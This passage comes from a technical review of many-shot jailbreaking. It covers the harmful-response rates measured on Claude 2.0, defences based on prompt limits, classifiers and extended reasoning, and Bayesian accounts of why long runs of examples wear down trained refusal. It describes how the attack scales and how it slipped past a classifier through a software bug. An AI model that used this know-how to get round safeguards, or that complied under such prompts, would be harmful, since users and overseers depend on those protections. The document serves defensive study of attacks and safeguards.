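The measured rates on Claude 2.0 show how tight the limit would have to be. At 300 tokens per exchange, different limits would have allowed the following results on policy-breaking requests:

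| Limit in tokens | Exchanges that fit | Harmful response rate, by category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 16 | 0–6% |
| 9,600 | 32 | 4–18% |
| 19,200 | 64 | 14–37% |
| 38,400 | 128 | 29–65% |

Only the first limit keeps the rate low in every category. It would restrict prompts to about 3,600 words, too few for a long contract or most codebases. Even this limit would not prevent the insults, which took only about eight examples. Anil and colleagues reject the approach because it makes the model less useful.

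A limit on message length makes more sense for a single product than for the whole model. A shop's customer-service assistant rarely needs to read more than a few paragraphs from a customer. The business that runs it can set a limit without affecting anyone who uses the same model to analyse documents.

### Why a separate classifier is harder to affect

A classifier is a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer and can stop it partway through.

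Many-shot jailbreaking uses the examples in the prompt to change what the main model is likely to write next. These examples can't affect the judgement of an output classifier that receives only the answer. An input classifier does receive them, but developers train it to label a conversation rather than continue it. Each harmful exchange gives it more evidence of an attack, so longer attacks should be easier to detect.

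An attack on a guarded service succeeds only if the model complies and the classifier misses the result:

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model complies)

Taking minus the logarithm of each side turns the product into a sum:

−log P(success) = −log P(model complies) − log P(classifier misses it, given that the model complies)

If the classifier misses one harmful answer in 20, and that rate doesn't change with the number of examples or the length of the prompt, the last term is always 3.0. The attack then can't succeed more than 5% of the time, even if the model complies every time. The classifier therefore gives the service a floor, which is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues wanted from training.

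An early result fits this reasoning. Peng and colleagues reported in 2024 that the plain form of many-shot jailbreaking had a success rate of zero against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B when each was guarded by an input classifier, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2. They mention the result only briefly and give no sample size. It applies only to that classifier and the plain attack.

Peng and colleagues then studied how quickly a classifier could adapt to new attacks. They fine-tuned it on one successful example of each attack and about 1,000 machine-written variants, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Attack success fell by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, averaged over the attacks and the three guarded models.

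The altered many-shot jailbreaking prompts contained more examples than those used in training. The 93.6% therefore partly reflects how well the classifier generalises to longer prompts, which was the main doubt about retraining the model itself. But it is an average over several very different attacks, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handled the longer many-shot prompts specifically.

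### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system of this kind that Anthropic developed. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A model without safety training generates requests and answers for each item on the list, and the researchers use this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer again after each token, so the service can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

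The researchers first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

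Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, and they note that none of the successful attacks used the method. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a measured success rate, because participants chose their own methods and the main results don't include how many tried long many-shot prompts. The prototype was also impractical, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

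On a sample of the participants' prompts, the classifiers prevented many more harmful answers than the model's own refusals did. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests on 5,681 attempts, which used methods held out of the classifiers' training data. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The many-shot paper was among the sources for the attacks, but the main results don't include a separate figure for many-shot prompts.

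### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system use much less compute. Their classifiers evaluate each answer together with the prompt, instead of the answer alone. In the final design, a simple probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations that the guarded model has already produced.

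The researchers again paid people to attack the systems, this time with eight target questions. They counted a serious failure when one attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares four versions, and lower is better in every column:

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
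|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, assuming the earlier design adds roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough because the two papers' versions of the earlier design are not identical.

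The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. The newest system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the earlier design's rate. The four systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Still, 1,700 hours of attacks produced no method that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

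The 0.05% refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which is about eight times higher. Most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design, since their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

These results provide little evidence about many-shot jailbreaking specifically. The main results again include no separate many-shot figure. For the tests that compared probes with other classifiers, the researchers cut the data to 20,000 tokens, enough for about 67 exchanges of the usual length. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts were more than three times as long. The argument that the examples don't affect a classifier is also weaker for the probe, because the probe reads the activations of a model that has just processed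 them. The probe may still work well on such prompts, but this would need to be tested.

The classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass harm. They aren't designed to stop a model from insulting users or helping with fraud, so most of the behaviour in the 2024 experiments falls outside their scope. A provider could write a broader constitution, but covering more commonplace subjects would probably cause more false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

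### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against many-shot attacks. They had not trained either model to resist these attacks.

Their main many-shot test used arithmetic and other mathematics problems, so no answer was dangerous. The attacker filled a marked passage with examples of wrong answers, and the prompt told the model to ignore that passage and solve the problem after it. The attack succeeded if the model copied the pattern in the examples, for instance by answering 42 or adding one to the correct answer.

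Longer attacks succeeded more often, as in the earlier experiments. But at any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more compute for reasoning. In one published case with 22 examples, the model's reasoning includes 42 as a possible answer, then refers back to the instruction to ignore the passage and works out the correct product.

An exception occurred when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven. Models with very little reasoning time rarely gave that answer, and the attack's success rate rose with extra reasoning before it fell. The researchers think that with so little reasoning time, the models lacked the compute to follow the attacker's pattern.

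Unlike the basic attack, the mathematics test used a prompt with an explicit rule that settled what the model should do, and its examples included text arguing for the wrong answer. The results therefore show that reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule despite many contrary examples, but not that it helps when the model has to judge for itself whether a request is harmful.

The evidence on whether extra reasoning protects against harmful requests is mixed. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of requests, which left little room for improvement. On a reworded version of the same requests, success reached 25%, and extra reasoning gave no clear benefit. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were ambiguous. For example, an answer about how students have plagiarised might count as general information or as help with cheating. More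 reasoning can't resolve such cases if the policy doesn't settle them.

A separate test with 40 human attackers found that more reasoning also made o1-preview harder to attack outside mathematics. The attackers needed an average of 11 attempts to get a prohibited answer at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. At each of the three levels in between, they needed about 16. These attackers could use any method, so the figures are not specific to many-shot prompts.

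*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, which would make it a supplement to training rather than a replacement. Each additional step also takes time and compute, and Sharma and colleagues cite the delay as a drawback compared with classifiers. The o1 study doesn't give this overhead as a percentage, so extra reasoning and classifiers are hard to compare directly.

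### Protecting a service and releasing a model

A low harmful response rate on a guarded service doesn't show that the model itself resists the attack, because many-shot prompts sent to the service test the model, the classifiers and any hidden warnings together. The published classifier results therefore can't show whether a newer model's curve is flatter than Claude 2.0's. Researchers would have to test the model without those protections to find out.

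Defences outside the model also depend on the software that connects their parts. During the 2025 tests, one reported attack initially seemed to succeed completely against Anthropic's prototype. The cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

A provider can replace a classifier or rewrite a warning without retraining its main model. This is useful if a new attack appears, and it avoids the risk that further training will damage the model's ability to learn from harmless examples in the prompt.

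Companies that host open-weight models can still use these defences. For example, Peng and colleagues experimented on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, but they could still put a classifier in front of the models. A person who runs a private copy can leave out the classifier and the warning, and can set any prompt limit that the model and hardware allow.

Reasoning is partly an exception, because the ability to reason is in the weights. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also make open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only when the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. When the steps were visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Anyone running a private copy can read those steps and cut the reasoning short.

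For private copies, that leaves only whatever protection the developer has trained into the weights.

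## Whether trained refusal is only a prior

One explanation of many-shot jailbreaking describes a chat model as a mixture of two assistants, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. In this account, refusal training sets the prior, which is the probability of each assistant before the prompt is taken into account, and gives nearly all the weight to the refusing one. Each example of compliance in the prompt shifts some weight back to the complying one, and the updated probability is called the posterior.

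The hypothesis that trained refusal is only a prior combines three claims:

1. The model's answers are a mixture of the two behaviours, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
2. Refusal training makes the starting weight of the harmful behaviour very small, but not zero.
3. Refusal training changes nothing else. The harmful behaviour stays intact, and each example counts for as much as it did before.

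The third claim matters most for safety because, if it is true, more refusal training can only increase the number of examples the attack needs. Some kinds of training might stop the attack if the claim is false, even though the first two are true.

### A theorem about mixtures

A year before the many-shot paper, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result of this kind. They score every sentence for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as

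P = ρ·P₋ + (1 − ρ)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and ρ is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The formula applies to whole stretches of text, so a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' theorem, the weight of P₋ after a prompt *s* is

ρ·P₋(s) / (ρ·P₋(s) + (1 − ρ)·P₊(s))

A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore makes the whole model behave more like P₋.

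The theorem has two further conditions. First, each sentence written by P₋ must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than some fixed amount β on average, however much text comes before it. (β is measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.) Second, P₋ must have an expected score of γ or lower after every possible prompt, where γ is negative. Then for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

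(log(1/ρ) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The prior ρ appears only inside a logarithm, so even a huge reduction in it adds few sentences. With β = 10, ε = 0.1 and a prior of about one in 500 million, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Squaring the prior, to about one in 250 quadrillion, raises this to 4.4.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/ρ) at 18 to 30 for Llama models, on behaviours such as agreeableness. With the same ε, those values imply prompts of one to seven sentences. To test the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of the true P₋, which nobody can extract from a model. Text sampled from the copy turned the original model's behaviour negative after about three sentences.

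Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples before it often complied with policy-breaking requests. The gap is unsurprising, because models probably resist those requests more strongly than they resist making disagreeable remarks, and text from a model trained to misbehave may be unusually strong evidence.

The theorem also extends to ordinary conversations. When the model refuses a request, the refusal becomes part of the prompt and counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh it. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this problem because the attacker writes the assistant's replies. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps little, since choosing the best of 100 adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the numerator of the formula.

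The theorem supports a slightly narrower claim than Anil and colleagues' summary, which says that, if models do Bayesian inference, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the parts may not meet the theorem's conditions. For instance, training might leave no component that still behaves badly after a long run of harmful examples. The evidence per sentence might also shrink as the prompt grows, in which case the required length could depend on the prior in a different way. Even if the theorem holds, the required prompt could be a billion tokens long, which would not threaten any current product.

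One of the team's own measurements also counts against the third claim. On both behaviours they tested, they estimated β to be five times as high for the chat model as for a Llama model without refusal training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. The number of sentences needed to bring it out is roughly log(1/ρ)/β, so a fivefold rise in β would cancel the benefit of lowering the prior from one in 100 to one in 10 billion.

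### The Bayesian law for two hypotheses

The theorem establishes that a sufficiently long prompt exists, but not how compliance grows as the prompt gets longer. Arora and colleagues derived a formula for this growth. In the case of two hypotheses, let *H* be that the assistant complies with harmful requests and *R* that it refuses. *H* has prior probability ρ. Each example of compliance has probability *p* under *H* and a smaller probability *q* under *R*.

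If the examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, *n* of them have probability p^n under *H* and q^n under *R*. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H after n examples) = ρ·p^n / (ρ·p^n + (1 − ρ)·q^n)

The next harmful answer has probability *p* if *H* is true and *q* if *R* is true. Weighting these by the posterior probabilities gives the Bayesian law:

P(harmful answer) = (ρ·p^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)·q^(n+1)) / (ρ·p^n + (1 − ρ)·q^n)

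The derivation treats all the examples as identical, so it describes an average example. It is easier to see what happens in terms of odds, the probability of *H* divided by the probability of *R*:

odds after n examples = prior odds × (p/q)^n

Suppose that each example is twice as likely under *H* as under *R*, so it doubles the odds. The table shows the resulting probability of *H* for two invented priors:

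| Examples | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 52% |

About 20 examples overcome odds of one in a million, and about 40 overcome odds of one in a trillion. If training makes the harmful behaviour a million times less likely, the attacker therefore needs only about 20 more examples, or about 6,000 tokens.

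Reducing the evidence each example provides would be far more effective. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, overcoming odds of one in a million would take 145 examples. If each example left the odds unchanged, no number of examples would be enough.

In the strict law, *p* and *q* determine both how much each example shifts the odds and how often each assistant gives the harmful answer. The 2-to-1 ratio in this example therefore means that the "refusing" assistant complies half as often as the harmful one. If it complied a thousandth as often, each example would multiply the odds by 1,000, and two examples would raise odds of one in a million to even, but jailbreaking a real model takes many more.

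Arora and colleagues therefore added an efficiency coefficient, κ, which replaces *n* with κn throughout the law. A κ of 0.1 reduces evidence of 1,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1. They justify the coefficient by noting that examples vary in length and in how informative they are. But a low κ also means that the model learns much less from each example than it would under the strict law.

### Why the Bayesian law is not a power law

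Under the Bayesian law, the attack gains certainty very quickly once the harmful hypothesis is ahead. At 2-to-1 evidence, each further example halves the remaining chance of a refusal. Under a power law with α = 1, halving it takes a doubling of the whole prompt. The table compares the two, starting from the same chance at 20 examples. It assumes that the harmful assistant always complies and the refusing one never does:

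| Examples | Chance of not complying, Bayesian law | Chance of not complying, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.09% | 36% |
| 40 | 0.00009% | 28% |
| 80 | almost zero | 15% |

On a log-log graph of the NLL, a power law is a straight line, while this Bayesian curve falls more and more steeply. Anil and colleagues' curves for the personality questions stay roughly straight. This is evidence against the simplest Bayesian account, but it is not conclusive, because averaging over many questions can make steep individual curves look like a power law.

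The competing formulas differ in how fast the log odds of compliance grow with the number of examples, *n*. They grow in proportion to *n* in the Bayesian law and in proportion to a power of *n* in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. Under a power law without a floor, the chance of not complying is about C·n^(−α) once it is small, so the log odds are about α·log n − log C. Each new example then adds about α/n to the log odds, so the hundredth example adds about a tenth as much as the tenth.

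Claude 2.0's answers to the deception questions show a similar slowdown. The last column below gives the factor by which each added example multiplied the odds of a harmful answer, on average, since the previous row:

| Examples | Harmful response rate | Odds | Factor per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.9% | 0.06 | – |
| 32 | 18.4% | 0.23 | 1.083 |
| 64 | 36.7% | 0.58 | 1.030 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 1.05 | 1.009 |
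| 205 | 72.7% | 2.66 | 1.012 |

If the evidence were constant and every question equally resistant, the factor would be the same in every row where the rate was well away from its limits. Instead, the amount by which the factor exceeds 1 shrinks to about a seventh of its initial size. Averaging over easy and hard questions could produce this slowdown, so the table rules out a single Bayesian curve for the whole set but doesn't rule out a separate curve for each question.

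### Small models fine-tuned in two ways

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on small models trained from scratch. The training data came from five random processes, each producing sequences with its own statistical pattern. The five were equally common, so the researchers knew the correct prior. The in-context examples were short sequences from one process, and the model had to work out which process had produced them.

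Fitting the law gave estimates of the priors that were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. This supports the idea that the fitted prior can correspond to something real.

The researchers compared formulas by dividing the typical error by the average measured value, so an error of 0.05 is about 5% of the average. The law did best when they fitted it to only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. When they fitted the first 10%, though, the power law was more accurate for the three largest of the five models.

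They then used supervised fine-tuning to make the models favour one process, training only on sequences from it, so that the other four represented the suppressed behaviour. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process. Smaller amounts changed the prior strongly but had little effect on how well the models could continue the other patterns, as the prior hypothesis predicts. Larger amounts also damaged that ability.

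Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted, so a fixed amount of refusal training might leave them with a higher prior for harmful behaviour.

The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of sequences to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better sequence came from the favoured process and the worse one from any of the other four. DPO changed much more than just the prior. It reduced the probabilities the models gave to correct continuations of all five patterns, including the favoured one, which can happen because the method rewards only the difference in likelihood between the two sequences.

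All the formulas also fitted less well after fine-tuning. The Bayesian law's error rose from 0.028 before fine-tuning to 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the other formulas fitted about as badly. The fitted parameters are therefore least reliable for the fine-tuned models, whose training they are meant to explain.

The supervised results support a limited version of the prior hypothesis, in which light training mostly changes the prior. The DPO results show that the hypothesis does not hold for training in general. Dai and Patel's work on OLMo also supports this conclusion, since training on pairs of answers changed how examples affected the model's compliance.

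### Fits to seven larger models

The researchers next fitted the formulas to the seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, using six sets of questions. For the harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase rather than a whole answer, so the results depend less on exact wording.

The first row below gives their average errors. The other two come from averaging their results for individual models and question sets. The logistic formula is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of *n*:

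| Questions | Bayesian law | Power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| Harmful requests | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Personality questions | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. The logistic formula has no Bayesian derivation, yet it fitted at least as well as the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues therefore write that they "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners", only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with the data.

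The fits are worse on harmful requests, the questions that matter most, than the overall averages suggest. With every formula, the typical error on these requests was more than 60% of the average measured value, and for Gemma 2B it was larger than the average. These curves give little reason to prefer any of the three explanations.

The test was also not well suited to telling the laws apart. Arora and colleagues measured errors in the probability rather than in the NLL. If a model has a 1% chance of not complying and a formula predicts 0.001%, the probability is off by about one percentage point, but the NLL is off by a factor of 1,000. The Bayesian law and the power law disagree most when the model almost always complies, as in this example. The context windows were also short, between 4,000 and 8,192 tokens.

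### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues tested the prior hypothesis on a real model by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour on the harmful requests and on all three personality traits, but its posterior still approached 100% as the number of examples grew. They took this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task.

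The second result does little to support that conclusion, because the formula guarantees it. Whenever *p* is greater than *q*, the posterior for the harmful hypothesis must approach 100%, however small the prior is. Their published fits also show large differences in other parameters:

| Questions | κ, Base | κ, Instruct | p, Base | p, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
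| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover answers that express the trait and answers that reject it, which the researchers modelled together.

If training had changed only the prior, κ and *p* would be the same in both versions. But on the harmful requests, *p* fell from 85% to 39%. *p* is the probability that the curve approaches in very long prompts, so the floor rose from an NLL of 0.17 to 0.94. Anil and colleagues said that an effective defence would have to raise the floor or reduce the exponent.

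However, the rise may not reflect real resistance, because *p* describes only one opening phrase, and the Instruct version might comply just as often in different words. The fitted limit may also be an extrapolation, because the context window is 8,000 tokens. On the personality questions the change went the other way, and the Instruct version could become almost certain to give the bad answer, while the base version levelled off at a probability of around 60%.

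The differences in κ are harder to interpret, because the speed of learning also depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*. But every κ in the table is about 0.16 or lower, so each example had no more than about a sixth of the effect it would have under the strict law.

### Testing whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A good fit can't show that a model is Bayesian if other formulas fit equally well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the learner generates extra data from its own predictions and then treats that data as real, its prediction must not change on average.

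Take a learner that begins with no idea how biased a coin is, considers every bias equally likely, and sees one head. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip is a head. Suppose the learner imagines that flip before predicting the one after it:

- With probability 2/3 it imagines a head, and its prediction rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3 it imagines a tail, and its prediction falls to 1/2.

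The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. The imagined flip contains no new information, so it should have no effect on average.

Falck and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. Most of the models passed with 50 real coin flips and 25 generated ones, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from Bayesian predictions under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

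The researchers conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is fair for the strict hypothesis, but the test is demanding because errors can build up over a sequence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100, which is why the researchers kept the sequences short and removed outliers. In many-shot jailbreaking, errors can't build up in the same way because the attacker supplies all the examples.

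Another of their findings is more relevant to the attack. A Bayesian learner becomes more certain at a known rate as it sees more data. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than this, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the expected rate. This slow learning would fit the low values of κ in Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used small artificial datasets and models from 2023 or earlier, and none involved harmful requests.

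### Training that changes the effect of examples

Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope of the curve by training Llama 3.1 8B on long attacks, which is a direct objection to the third claim. Their results on insults are almost the opposite of what we would expect if trained refusal were only a prior. With sanitised input, the intercept was 0.37 both before and after training, while the slope changed from −0.013 to +0.005. By these measurements, insulting answers at the start of the prompt were about as unlikely after training as before, and only the effect of the examples changed.

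For long answers, a change in the starting chance of compliance could be hard to detect from the intercept. But a lower prior alone could not produce a positive slope, since it would only lower the starting odds for the same examples.

A Bayesian can reply that training changed what the examples are evidence of. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that, during training, text marked as the assistant's usually shows how the model should behave, whereas text from a user can contain anything. If a model has learned that an attacker probably wrote any long run of harmful replies, those replies are no evidence of how the real assistant behaves. The ratio *p*/*q* is then close to 1, and extra examples have little effect. The examples may even become evidence for refusing, which would explain the positive slope.

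This reply keeps the Bayesian account but drops the third claim. On this view, refusal depends partly on how the model interprets the prompt, and training can change that interpretation. This also explains the changes that DPO caused in the small models.

### One warning against 205 examples

A warning cut Claude 2.0's harmful response rate from 61% to 2%, which is hard to explain if a text's influence is proportional to its length. Wolf and colleagues proved, under somewhat stronger conditions, that well-behaved text at the start of a prompt delays the attack only in proportion to its length. They estimated the main part of the delay at up to about three sentences of attack for each sentence of protection. In their experiment with Llama 2, a standard protective prompt delayed misbehaviour by about one sentence.

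On that basis, a warning of fewer than 80 words should have offset perhaps two examples of the usual length, but it remained effective against 205. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because part of the warning came after the examples, but the difference is too large to ignore.

A Bayesian could treat the warning as a single, very strong piece of evidence. It lowered the odds of a harmful answer from about 1.6 to 0.02, a factor of 77. If further examples kept raising the odds by 1.2% each, as they did at the end of the deception curve, about 360 more would cancel the warning's effect. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different questions.

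Alternatively, the warning that the question may be a trick could change how the model interprets the examples, since examples in a trick prompt are poor evidence of how a real assistant behaves. In that case, adding 360 examples, or even several thousand, would make little difference. Both explanations are consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but they predict different curves, and the published experiment used too few examples to tell them apart.

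### Narrow examples and long prompts

Claude 2.0 did not give deceptive answers when the prompt contained only examples of discrimination. Two hypotheses alone can't explain this, because every example of compliance should favour the harmful assistant. Adding a third hypothesis explains the result.

Suppose that the prior odds, relative to an assistant that always refuses, are one in a million for an assistant that complies only with requests about discrimination and one in 100 million for an assistant that complies with anything. Each example is twice as likely under either of these as under refusal. After 40 examples about discrimination, the probabilities are as follows:

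| Hypothesis | Before | After 40 narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| Complies only about discrimination | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Complies with anything | 0.000001% | 1% |

The examples support the last two hypotheses equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 100 to 1. The chance of a deceptive answer can't rise much above 1%, no matter how many examples of discrimination the attacker adds. Varied examples would support only the last hypothesis, and 40 of them would make it almost certain.

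The Bayesian account answers this objection better than the others because it also predicts that the response rate with narrow examples should level off well below the rate with varied ones, even in very long prompts. But the level depends on the priors, which a researcher can choose after seeing the results.

Long input may also weaken refusal regardless of its content. A Bayesian account does not obviously predict this, because irrelevant text favours neither hypothesis.

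### What a flexible Bayesian account would still predict

A Bayesian account can fit almost any curve if we can use enough hypotheses and choose how likely each example is under each one. It can still be tested by checking whether the order of the examples affects the learner's probabilities. Falck and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that, under mild conditions, a learner whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the data is equivalent to a Bayesian learner with some prior and some set of hypotheses. If order does matter, no set of hypotheses can make the learner Bayesian in this sense.

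Researchers could therefore put the same 128 examples into a prompt in many different orders and measure the NLL of the same answer. A Bayesian model that treats the examples as an unordered collection should give nearly the same value each time. The test would also help explain why the evidence per example declines. The total evidence should be the same in every order if later examples count for less because they repeat earlier ones, but it will depend on which examples come first if the model discounts an example simply because of its position.

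The third claim has a separate test, which works whatever shape the curve has. In any Bayesian account with two hypotheses,

log odds after n examples = log prior odds + total evidence from the examples

If refusal training changes only the prior, it lowers the log odds of the harmful hypothesis by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. If training lowers them by 5 with no examples, it should also lower them by 5 with 16, 128 or 1,000. A reduction that grows with the number of examples would mean that training has also weakened the examples' effect, and one that shrinks would mean that training has strengthened it.

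This test differs from checking whether the exponent has changed. When a one-word harmful answer is very unlikely, its NLL is almost equal to minus the log odds, so a lower prior adds a constant to the NLL instead of multiplying it. Suppose 64 examples reduce the NLL from 12 to 6, and training then adds 6 to both values. The same examples now reduce it from 18 to 12, a fall of a third instead of a half. The slope on a log-log graph is shallower, even though each example provides as much evidence as before. A researcher who looked only at the slope would wrongly conclude that training had changed more than the prior.
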